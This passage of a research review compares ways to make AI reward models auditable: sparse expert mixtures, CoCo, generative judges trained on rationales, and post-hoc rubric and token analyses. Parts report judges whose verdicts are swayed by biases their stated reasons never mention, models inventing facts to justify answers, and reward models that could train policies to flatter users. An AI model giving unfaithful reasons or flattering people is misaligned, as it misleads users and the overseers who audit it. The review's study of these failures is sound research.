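where lossₖ is the expert's penalty on that example. The router then trains to reproduce the new weights. Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.001, so an expert whose loss is lower by just 0.01 gains a factor of about 22,000 over its rival. In effect, the router learns to pick whichever expert fits the new preference best. If all the experts prefer the same answers, moving weight between them achieves little.

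| Model | Trained on | Before | After 50 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture | Preference-700K | 46.29 | 72.10 | 25.81 |
| SARM | Preference-700K | 48.78 | 64.11 | 15.33 |
| Ordinary mixture | Preference-700K | 43.90 | 53.47 | 9.57 |
| Sparse mixture | LMArena | 57.40 | 79.18 | 21.78 |
| Ordinary mixture | LMArena | 62.33 | 78.71 | 16.38 |

When trained on preference-700K, the sparse mixture ended 18.6 points ahead of the ordinary one but lost 1.04 points on general preferences. Five examples were enough for a gain of about 14 points, and the advantage also appeared on an 8-billion-parameter base model. SARM's sparse features also adapted better than the ordinary mixture, which fits the idea that distinct parts are easier to recombine.

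The LMArena results are much less impressive. The sparse mixture gained more than the ordinary one mainly because it started five points lower, and it finished only half a point ahead. HyRe, an ensemble of 20 opaque scoring heads whose weights also adapt, beat both with 79.97.

The criteria in this test are also unusually difficult for a model that has learned average preferences. After training on preference-700K, the sparse mixture matched only about 30% of the choices of people who wanted humour, which left a lot of room to improve, and it reached 81%. For factual accuracy, it started at 79% and gained less than five points.

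A second test used five simulated users, each a different blend of ten existing reward models. The sparse mixture rose by 2.5 points to 94.1%, while the ordinary mixture fell by 0.7 to 92.7%. But a developer who noticed the fall could leave the ordinary mixture at 93.5%, which would reduce the sparse mixture's advantage to about 0.6 points, far smaller than the headline gain. How much such gains offset the loss depends a lot on how far real users are from the average, and the simulated users weren't far from it.

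### CoCo: how an expert judges

Routing weights show where an expert works but not which answers it favours, so Wang and colleagues proposed an alternative called Contribution-Contrast, or CoCo, in *Beyond Routing Weights* (August 2026).

CoCo looks at how much each expert does to separate two answers. For answers a and b,

contribution of expert k = πₖ × |rₖ(a) − rₖ(b)|.

Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.9 and scores the two answers 1.0 and 0.9. It contributes 0.09 to the difference between their overall scores. A second expert has a weight of 0.1 but scores them 2.0 and −1.0, so it contributes 0.30. The second expert contributes more than three times as much as the first, although the routing weights alone suggest that the first mattered more.

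To describe an expert, the team picked the ten pairs of answers where the expert's contribution was largest. They gave these to a language model, told it which answer the expert had favoured in each pair, and asked it to find the common pattern. They also changed the training to apply the three terms to the contributions instead of the routing weights.

The resulting descriptions are much closer to what an auditor needs. On preference-700K, one expert rewards "Lengthy, conversational elaborations rather than concise, direct answers", and another scores generic, textbook-style exposition above direct answers. These look much like the biases that Bharadwaj and colleagues had to suspect in advance and test with specially written pairs. On Reddit, one expert scores blunt, sardonic humour above polite replies, a preference that a company might not want in its chatbot.

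CoCo's accuracy on preference-700K was slightly lower than the sparse mixture's. The comparison also included SARM and WIMHF, a method for describing preference data.

| | Accuracy, preference-700K | Fidelity | Agreement | Accuracy, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture | 84.43 | 0.264 | 87.9% | 70.40 |
| CoCo | 83.55 | 0.357 | 97.4% | 68.64 |
| SARM | 75.72 | 0.063 | 64.4% | 62.73 |
| WIMHF | 60.43 | 0.202 | 59.7% | 65.47 |

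Fidelity is the correlation between how an expert or feature behaves on new examples and whether a language model judges that those examples fit the description of that expert or feature. Agreement is how often an expert prefers the same answer as the whole model, on the examples where the expert matters most by the method's own measure. Results for the sparse mixture and CoCo are averages over five runs, and those for SARM and WIMHF come from single runs.

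CoCo's better explanations lowered accuracy by a further 0.9 points on preference-700K and 1.8 on Reddit compared with the sparse mixture. Compared with the June paper's single head, which scored 83.52 on preference-700K, CoCo lost nothing on that dataset and about two points on Reddit. With a different base model, CoCo was slightly more accurate than the sparse mixture on Reddit, so the further loss may not be general.

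I would be more cautious about the agreement figure. The CoCo paper reports that a model trained without the three terms reached 99.8% on Reddit because all its experts preferred the same answers. A more demanding test is whether removing an expert changes the model's verdict. Among the examples where the removed expert had contributed most, CoCo's verdict changed on only 1.3% in preference-700K and 7.2% in Reddit, as the other experts usually favoured the same answer. Three of the 20 experts on preference-700K have the same description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints." An auditor can see what an expert rewards, but usually can't say that this expert alone explains the verdict.

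### SARM and WIMHF in the same comparison

SARM scores 75.72, nearly eight points below the single head on preference-700K. This seems to contradict its developers' claim that interpretability had not reduced its quality, but the comparison isn't matched. SARM starts from a general-purpose language model, while the mixtures are built on a reward model already trained on preference data. SARM also had 36,000 training pairs here, compared with 80,000 in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. The result shows that SARM's performance is hard to carry over to a new setting, but not how much of the gap comes from the autoencoder.

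WIMHF's 60.43 needs even more care, because nobody designed WIMHF as a competitive reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, built it to find out what a preference dataset teaches. It works in three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each of the two answers into a list of numbers, and WIMHF subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
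2. A language model reads pairs that strongly activate a feature and describes how the two answers differ, for example "uses emojis".
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people prefer an answer, after allowing for length.

Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. On the remaining data, WIMHF's features predicted preferences with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a black-box reward model got 0.766. With about four features per pair, WIMHF captured roughly two-thirds of the black-box model's improvement over guessing.

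In the CoCo comparison, Wang and colleagues tested WIMHF on its own split of each dataset, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the other three. It is still fair to conclude that a lab shouldn't use WIMHF's 32 features as its reward model.

### If a lab does not personalise its models

A lab that trains one chatbot for everyone gets no direct benefit from a reward model that adapts to each user, but it still has to accept the lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues more or less concede this by recommending the sparse mixture mainly to developers who want interpretability and personalisation. I think the objection is right about the 25.81 points, and it also applies to many labs that do personalise, because they have other ways to do it.

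The simplest way to personalise an opaque reward model is to write the user's wish into the prompt. Shen and colleagues tried this with a single-head model trained on preference-700K, and it scored 80.0% on nine criteria from the pineapple-pizza dataset. Their mixture with an adapted router, built on the same base, scored 81.1%. The sparse mixture's 72.1% comes from seven criteria and a different set-up, so it isn't strictly comparable, but none of these scores is evidence that personalisation requires an auditable reward model. Pitis and colleagues also found that two existing opaque models rose from about 52% to 87% when the prompt included the criterion.

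Learning from examples has a clearer advantage when users don't state what they want. But Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer a written profile from 32 of a simulated user's choices. Giving that profile to an opaque reward model they had fine-tuned to follow such context raised its accuracy from 52.8% to 76.2%, averaged over five users. The profile is ordinary text, so a person can read and correct it.

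An adapted reward model also has to change what the chatbot writes. Training a separate policy for each user is expensive, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but a lab could instead have one policy write several answers and use the adapted model to pick one. Wang and colleagues trained small policies for two criteria and compared each with a policy trained on the unadapted model. On creativity, a language model rated the personalised policy's answers better on 53% of 200 prompts and the other policy's better on 45.5%. The difference of 15 prompts could easily be chance.

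One benefit that doesn't depend on having different models for different users is that a lab could adjust the reward model for everyone. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the weight of the expert most associated with a quality, such as clarity. When that expert got all the weight, more than 60% of the verdicts that had been wrong by that criterion became right. A lab that wanted its chatbot to be clearer could try this before paying for new labels. However, raising the weight of randomly chosen experts also changed many verdicts, so the lab would need to check what else had changed.

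The other benefit is finding bad training data. Using WIMHF, Movva and colleagues found that an answer on LMArena was 31 percentage points less likely to win if it refused the request, after allowing for length. Voters often preferred a toxic answer instead. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. For a lab with a single chatbot, this benefit is probably worth more than the personalisation gain. But the lab doesn't need an auditable reward model to get it, because it can correct the data with WIMHF and then train an opaque model on the result.

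## The case for judges that write out their reasons

A lab would want a more accurate reward model whether or not it personalises its chatbots, and many researchers expect generative judges to be more accurate. A scalar model must produce a score in a single pass, whereas a judge can work through a maths problem or check a word limit before it gives a verdict. An auditor can also read what the judge writes. If such judges do score higher, the main drawback of this transparency is the extra computing. The text is only useful for an audit, though, if the reasons in it are good and actually led to the verdict.

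### Training a judge on its verdicts

A developer can simply ask a chatbot to act as a judge, but most recent designs add reinforcement learning on preference pairs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, use a typical version:

1. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, then writes eight separate assessments, each ending in a verdict.
2. An assessment earns 1 if its verdict matches the labeller's choice, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if it breaks the required format.
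3. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. The algorithm makes assessments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose six of the eight assessments end in the right verdict. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right assessment gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, that pair provides no training signal.

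Training applies the same advantage to every word of an assessment, so it reinforces bad reasons whenever they end in the right verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that this matters far more for judging than for maths. A judge with only two possible verdicts will be right half the time by guessing, whereas bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer to a maths problem because there are so many possible wrong answers.

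The best kind of reasoning also depends on the question. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one judge to cover many criteria and another to solve the task before checking the answers against its solution. Compared with an ordinary judge, covering many criteria raised accuracy by 1.1 points on matters of taste but lowered it by 2.0 points on questions with a correct answer. Solving the task first lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on matters of taste but raised it by 0.6 points on questions with a correct answer. A judge that learned to use each style where it fits improved on both kinds of question.

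### Scores against scalar models

Two newer benchmarks are harder for reward models than the first RewardBench. RM-Bench tests whether a model notices small errors, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. JudgeBench uses difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, where one answer is objectively right.

The table compares scalar models, including two from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), with judges from Wu and colleagues, *Skill-RM* (2026) and Alibaba's Qwen team. The Qwen judge is from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

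| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, largest dataset | Scalar | 97.8 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| Fast-Slow, Qwen3 8B, always reasoning | Judge | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Qwen team's judge, Qwen3 30B | Judge | – | 87.1 | 82.0 |
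| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5 27B | Judge | – | 91.5 | 82.1 |

The judges' reputation comes from comparisons with older scalar models, which did badly on RM-Bench. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters got only 42.1% of the hard pairs right, which is worse than guessing. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model gets 93.5% of them right without writing out any reasons, and it has the highest score in every column of the table. A reward model can therefore judge correctly despite an elaborate style without written reasoning, though the older results made it reasonable to conclude otherwise.

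That model learned from about 40 million preference pairs, so its lead over the judges may come more from its data than from its design. The closest to a matched comparison is between two modes of Wu and colleagues' model, which can answer with or without reasoning. With the same 8-billion-parameter base and the same 20,000 training pairs, reasoning raised its score from 87.5 to 91.9 on RewardBench, from 80.3 to 88.2 on RM-Bench and from 65.1 to 72.4 on JudgeBench. The match isn't perfect, because the reasoning mode had a further round of training and the mode without reasoning reads both answers together, which an ordinary scalar model doesn't do.

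The scalar Skywork model averages 83.2 across the three benchmarks, and the reasoning mode on the same Qwen3 base averages 84.2. Wu and colleagues put the Skywork model's training data at 20 million annotations. Reasoning therefore improved accuracy about as much as a thousand times more data. This is a strong argument for a reasoning judge if a lab has little preference data, but a lab that already has tens of millions of pairs may gain little.

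Small score differences between papers mean very little here, because papers can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. An earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 64.7 on RM-Bench in Skywork's own paper and 72.1 in Wu and colleagues' paper. The 32-billion-parameter judge RM-R1 scores 56.1 on JudgeBench in *Skill-RM* and 78.8 in the Qwen team's paper.

Rubrics don't reliably raise scores either. Rubric-RM pairs a model that writes a rubric for each prompt with a model that grades by it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that using the rubrics lowered the 4-billion-parameter grader's score from 78.7 to 71.7 on RewardBench and from 56.5 to 51.3 on five domains of RewardBench 2. Presumably, a rubric that omits important criteria can lead a grader to reject an answer it would otherwise have picked.

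A reward model can also score an answer against a stated principle in a single pass. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that such a model scored 1.1 points higher on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. An auditor learns which principle the model applied but gets no explanation of the score.

### What the reasoning costs

The 8-billion-parameter Fast-Slow model took 0.12 seconds to reach a verdict without reasoning and 27 seconds with it, about 230 times as long. If a step of policy training needed 512 verdicts, producing them one at a time would take about a minute without reasoning and nearly four hours with it. Labs run many verdicts in parallel, which shortens both times, but the reasoning judge still generates hundreds or thousands of extra word fragments per verdict.

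Several 2026 designs use less compute by having the judge reason only when its verdict is uncertain. The hybrid version of the Fast-Slow model first outputs A or B. It then checks the gap between the probabilities of A and B, and how much probability went to words that aren't verdicts. If both checks indicate uncertainty, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which triggers the reasoning.

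The hybrid was about as accurate as the version that always reasons, averaging 84.3 against 84.2, and used 22.5% fewer tokens. It took 19.1 seconds on average instead of 26.1, still about 160 times as long as a quick verdict. The saving was 44% on RewardBench but under 10% on JudgeBench, where most pairs are hard enough to need reasoning.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different sign of doubt. Its model produces several quick answers and starts long reasoning only if fewer than 80% of them agree. About 58% of the benchmark samples didn't need long reasoning.

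These savings leave some verdicts with no reasons to audit. The Fast-Slow hybrid gave 5,687 of its 14,632 test verdicts without reasons. Only 214 of those were wrong, so skipping the reasoning did little harm to accuracy. But the hybrid skips reasoning when it is confident, and a judge that had firmly learned to favour long answers would be confident in the verdicts this bias produced. A lab that wanted to audit the skipped verdicts would have to generate reasoning for at least a random sample of them.

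### Whether the reasons match human ones

A judge can reach the right verdict but give poor reasons for it. In one example from Wang, Wang and colleagues, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the better answer, citing its structure, and describes both as factually correct. The human reviewer picks the same answer because the other contains historical errors.

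The Qwen team's measure of this problem, rationale consistency, is the share of a human expert's reasons that also appear in the judge's list. Wang, Liu and colleagues built the test from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their choices:

1. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into single points backed by evidence, dropping repetition and vague opinions. The team kept cases with three to seven points.
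2. The judge being tested listed its five main reasons, most important first, and then gave its verdict.
3. Another language model scored how well each of the judge's reasons matched each human point, from 0 to 1.
4. A program paired reasons with points to get the highest total score, using each at most once. Otherwise, a judge could write one broad reason and get credit for several points.

For each case, consistency is the total score divided by the number of human points, and the final figure averages this over all cases.

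One prompt asked for advertisements for an app called Tips, about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100. The expert chose answer B and made four points. Answer A left out the app's name, used hashtags and went over the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 compared the lengths with the limit and noticed both the missing name and B's omission, so it matched three of the four points and scored 75%. o3-mini matched none of them and scored zero. It praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters".

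The pattern also appeared among the 19 models tested. Accuracy was similar for o3 and o3-mini, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash differed in the same way. The best models scored only about 0.4 for rationale consistency. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the best score today may well be higher.

The measure seems fairly stable. Replacing the model that does the matching barely changed the scores, and the ranking of judges was similar on creative-writing cases reviewed by different people (a rank correlation of 0.85).

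A score of 0.4 means that the judge's five reasons covered about 40% of one expert's points, not that 60% of its reasons were bad. Two good reviewers can prefer the same essay for different reasons, so a second expert wouldn't score 1.0 either. It is hard to tell how bad 0.4 is without knowing what that expert would score. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is more informative than either score, since both were scored against the same experts.

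Wang, Wang and colleagues used a looser test, checking whether a judge's critique agreed with the human critique on the core arguments. Among correct verdicts, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's came with a flawed critique, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. "Flawed" is again a strong word for disagreement with one reviewer. But on a small set of 49 critiques that the team had labelled by hand, this scoring method was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% when the same model assessed the critique without seeing the human one.

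### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The Qwen team's remedy is to change the reward so that a right verdict earns nothing unless some of its reasons match the expert's:

reward = rationale score × verdict score.

The verdict score is 1 or 0. The rationale score rewards the judge for matching human points and for putting its best reasons first. For each matching reason, the program calculates what fraction of the reasons up to that position match. It adds these fractions and divides by the number of human points. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If only the fourth and fifth match, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16.

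Both parts are necessary. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

| | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| RM-Bench, 30 billion parameters | – | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, 30 billion parameters | – | 75.7 | 82.0 |

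Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons in which the judge praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell to almost zero, and accuracy improved by 2.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on JudgeBench. A 14-billion-parameter judge gained 3.1 and 9.1 points. Because the team changed only the reward, this is good evidence that a lab doesn't have to give up accuracy to get better reasons. But the gain in consistency was much smaller on creative writing. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning what HelpSteer3's experts tend to mention.

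The remedy did less well when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran it for *EnGRICH*. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it scored 65.9 on a small Qwen3 model, the same as training on verdicts alone, and 66.6 on a Gemma 3 model, where training on verdicts alone scored 67.4. But the remedy needs human explanations, which only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had. Roughly equal accuracy from a fifth of the data is hardly a failure, though it does show that a lab with few explanations may do just as well by training on verdicts alone for all its pairs.

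Other methods try to get more out of a small number of human explanations. Wang, Wang and colleagues train a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human's, and use its predictions on pairs that have no human explanation. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, the gain over verdict-only training is 3.2 points based on the averages the paper reports, but 1.9 points when calculated from the seven benchmark scores it lists. Each training step took 26% longer.

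EnGRICH has the second model write a rubric for each pair instead. It then labels every point in the rubric as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique with two matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 4/7, or 0.57. A false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The judge gets this score as a bonus when its verdict is right, and if all its attempts at a pair are wrong, it can use the rubric to try again. EnGRICH's judges averaged 69.2 and 70.3 on the two base models, about three points above verdict-only training. On the Gemma model, the bonus cut the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques from 26% to 17%. The finished judge works without the rubric, so an auditor reads only its critique.

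Policies trained with each group's own judge also beat those trained with a verdict-only judge, although other experiments have found that training with judges that reason can produce worse policies. The remaining drawback is the extra labelling. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that reviewers who already explain their choices need only list their points separately, but most preference datasets record only the choice.

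### Whether the reasons caused the verdict

A judge could list every reason an expert would give and still have picked the answer for its length. Rationale consistency can't detect this, because it only compares the judge's written reasons with the expert's. To find out what caused a verdict, researchers have to change a possible cause, such as the answer's length, and see whether the verdict changes.

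In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers falsely labelled as dating from 2025 and 1950, then swapped the labels. The answers stayed the same, so only the labels could explain a consistent shift. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labelled 2025. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's shift was 71 points. The date never appeared in either model's reasons. Averaged over all the kinds of label tested, the label appeared in 10% of explanations for factual questions and 2% for creative writing.

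An auditor who read only those explanations would have missed a very large bias. But the test is weaker evidence against reasoning judges than it looks, because the required output put the choice first and a brief reason second, so the reason couldn't have influenced the choice. The six judges are also old, and each condition used only 100 pairs. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found much the same in the reasoning of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o was more easily swayed.

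Counting mentions is also a crude way to measure honesty. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint, and notes that a model may repeat a hint and then reject it. Similarly, in Marioriyad and colleagues' results, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual questions, but swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed its choices.

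Some evidence also suggests that writing out reasons affects the verdict. In Wu and colleagues' data, the same model reached a different verdict after reasoning in 18% of RewardBench cases, 16% of RM-Bench cases and 44% of JudgeBench cases. If the text merely justified a decision the model had already made, the two verdicts should nearly always agree. Some of the changes must be due to chance, because the judge picks its words partly at random. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 180 wrong verdicts but made 127 right verdicts wrong. The extra computation could also help in ways the stated reasons don't describe. A more direct test would be to replace the judge's reasons with reasons for the other answer and check whether the verdict changed.

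Research on the internal activity of language models gives more cause for doubt. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studied language models in general rather than judges. A simple classifier could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing that activity towards a different answer changed the final answer, and the model then sometimes invented facts to support the new answer or gave reasons that didn't lead to it.

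In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied judges' verdicts rather than their written reasons, using a test set in which the answer that looks better is usually worse. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people only 46% of the time, but a small classifier trained on the judges' internal activity reached 85%. Some of that came from learning that shorter answers tend to win on this test. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still reached 69%. They also edited the internal activity of 41 of the judges and traced the effects of position and length to particular pathways.

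A judge can contain information that favours the right answer and still give the wrong verdict because of a bias that its text may not mention. Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that a judge may not have used a piece of information to decide, even if that information is present inside it and editing its activity can change the verdict. The same caution applies to written reasons. Until someone tests whether a stated reason affects the verdict, an auditor should treat it as a suggestion about what to check.

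A lab can also require judges to base their scores on their written reasons. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare summaries with true, false or meaningless labels attached, and found that the labels influenced both the rankings and the explanations. In their alternative procedure, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source document. It can't edit the notes afterwards and must base its scores on them alone. This made the rankings and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. The notes can still be biased, but an auditor can check whether the cited passages support the score.

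## The case for keeping the opaque model and examining it afterwards

A lab can learn something about a reward model without changing how the model works. It trains whichever model scores highest, which in the last section's comparison was a scalar Skywork model, and inspects it afterwards. The lab gives up no accuracy, so the transparency tax is only what it spends on computing and staff time for the inspection. The value of this approach depends on how well people can explain a model that wasn't designed to be explained.

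### Turning a reward model into a rubric

OpenAI has tried this on its own reward models. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), which searches for a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's verdicts. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics. Each has a list of criteria, a description of each criterion and usually a scoring scheme.
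2. A second language model, the judge, compares pairs of answers using each rubric. A rubric earns a score for how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's on the same pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the rubric writer so that it produces more rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The program reviews the round's attempts and rewrites the rubric writer's prompt to reflect what worked.

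The reward model and the judge stay fixed throughout. ARGO's objective is to find the rubric that brings the judge's probabilities as close as possible to the reward model's, averaged over many pairs. If p is the reward model's probability that the first answer is better, and q is the judge's probability when it uses the rubric, ARGO minimises the average of

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

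This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the reward model gives the first answer an 80% chance of being better. A rubric that leads the judge to estimate 70% has a divergence of 0.026, and one that leads it to estimate 30% has a divergence of 0.53. Reversing a clear verdict therefore counts about 20 times as much as slightly understating it.

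Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on two reward models for chat. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from experts on OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users' model put relevance and usable output, such as code or a list of names, ahead of accuracy. It described concrete output as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." This reward model also seemed to give higher scores to answers that accepted the user's premise and lower scores to answers that refused to guess. A policy trained on it could learn to invent details that a user would notice only on a close reading, or to flatter people, as GPT-4o did.

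The experts' reward model favoured factual discipline. Its rubric penalised invented details, unrequested lists of options, and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. The two groups had seen different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't reflect their preferences alone.

A third reward model learned from people's comparisons of web pages with the same content but different designs. ARGO's rubric for it gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one pair, the reward model scored the better-looking page higher even though its buttons were broken. This was consistent with its training data, since people had been judging looks. The result is still a useful warning, because a lab that relied on this model alone could train a policy to build attractive pages that don't work. Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a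 second reward model that checks functionality.

### How much the rubric leaves out

On the ordinary users' data, the judge agreed with the reward model on about 76% of held-out pairs. Some of the disagreements may be on near-ties, where they matter little. But guessing would give 50% agreement, and a capable judge would agree with the reward model on many easy pairs with any rubric, so the rubric itself explains less than 76% of the verdicts. Rubrics trained on the users' own choices did worse, at about 64%, probably because individual choices are noisier than a reward model's.

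The rubrics for the experts' model also became less explicit as they became more accurate. Early ones had strict rules, such as a cap of 3 on the overall score of any answer with an invented citation. Later ones replaced most of these rules with weights, such as 30% for doing the task and 20% for accuracy. By the last 400 of 1,000 training steps, most of the weights were gone too, and the rubrics left it to the judge to combine the criteria. An auditor can see which criteria a rubric like this includes, but not how the judge will score an answer when accuracy conflicts with brevity.

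ARGO also produces one rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues say may be too coarse when the domain includes both sales reports and legal documents. They don't know how reliably someone could remove an unwanted preference by editing the rubric, or whether the edit would lead to a better policy. To find out, they propose training policies against a judge that uses the edited rubric. But a lab that adopted this approach would be replacing its opaque model with a generative judge, and could lose the accuracy it wanted to protect. It could instead use the rubric to identify unwanted preferences, then collect better data and retrain the opaque model.

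### Scoring every possible word

A rubric summarises how a reward model treats typical answers, so it can easily miss rare ones. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the reply to one very narrow question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

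Two reward models from the same developer ranked words very differently. One put words like "love" and "wonder" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code. Both scored some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", extremely low. The team attributes this to these words appearing disproportionately often in the rejected answers that teach a reward model to avoid harm.

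Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors vote on which of two things they rank higher. It had 1.8 million votes on more than 7,000 items. The rank correlation between a reward model and the voters averaged 0.29 (Kendall's τ), so they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed on about 78%. Voters ranked the item "Black people" around 200th, but its average rank across the models was around 6,600th. The voters weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, so 0.29 is hard to interpret. But ranking "Black people" near the bottom would be alarming whatever the voters thought.

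The search also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, a preference few people would have thought to test. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, this held in eight of the ten models even after the team allowed for how positive each word was. The preference may come from the language models that the reward models started from. In a later study of ten leading reward models, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found significant differences in the values the models favour and traced those differences to the same source.

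A token search needs only the reward model's scores, and it covers every possible one-token answer. However, chatbots rarely answer in one word, and a low score for a bare word doesn't show how the reward model treats that word in a sensible sentence. There are far too many longer answers to score them all. When the team searched for high-scoring phrases with an optimisation method, many of the results were ungrammatical strings that a trained policy would be unlikely to write.

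### Tracing a score through the network

With the software library *reward-lens*, a researcher can look inside the model instead. A scalar reward model computes its score from a list of numbers, h, at the end of the network:

score = w · h + b,

where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Each component of the network adds something to h, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model has 32 layers with two components each, which gives 64 contributions, plus one from the initial encoding of the text.

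The arithmetic is exact, but it is a poor guide to causes. To test it, the library's developer replaced a component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse answer and measured how much the score changed. On one pair about helpfulness, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31.

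If contributions showed what mattered, the two measures would rank the components similarly. The rank correlation averaged −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Each average comes from only three pairs of answers, so the exact figures are unreliable, but none of the six correlations was above +0.13. The swaps are also a weak test at the first layer. Everything later in the network depends on that layer, so changing it is close to changing the answer itself and explains little about why the model preferred that answer.

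Another tool in the library finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, pushes the activity along it and records the change in the score. Its results are easier to read but need as much care. On the Skywork model, a push towards "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 per unit and a push towards "hedging" raised it by 0.71, although the two concepts are nearly opposite. Both directions may mostly capture something more general, such as how fluent an answer is. If so, an auditor who had tested only confidence would have wrongly concluded that the model rewards confidence itself.

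Computing the contributions takes about ten seconds per pair on one high-end graphics processor, while swapping all 64 components takes about half an hour. Running the swaps on all 695 or so test pairs would take two weeks on that processor. The library also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a lab's private reward model.

### Testing a reason by editing the answer

Neither a list of components nor a ranking of words explains why one ordinary answer beat another. *RewardExplainer* trains a small language model to do that, in three stages:

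1. GPT-4o writes possible reasons for the reward model's preference in 4,825 pairs of answers, and the small model learns to imitate them.
2. The small model proposes several reasons for each of 4,000 pairs. Another language model edits each named behaviour into the lower-scoring answer and out of the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model scores the edited versions.
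3. A reason passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Further training teaches the small model to prefer reasons that pass to reasons that don't.

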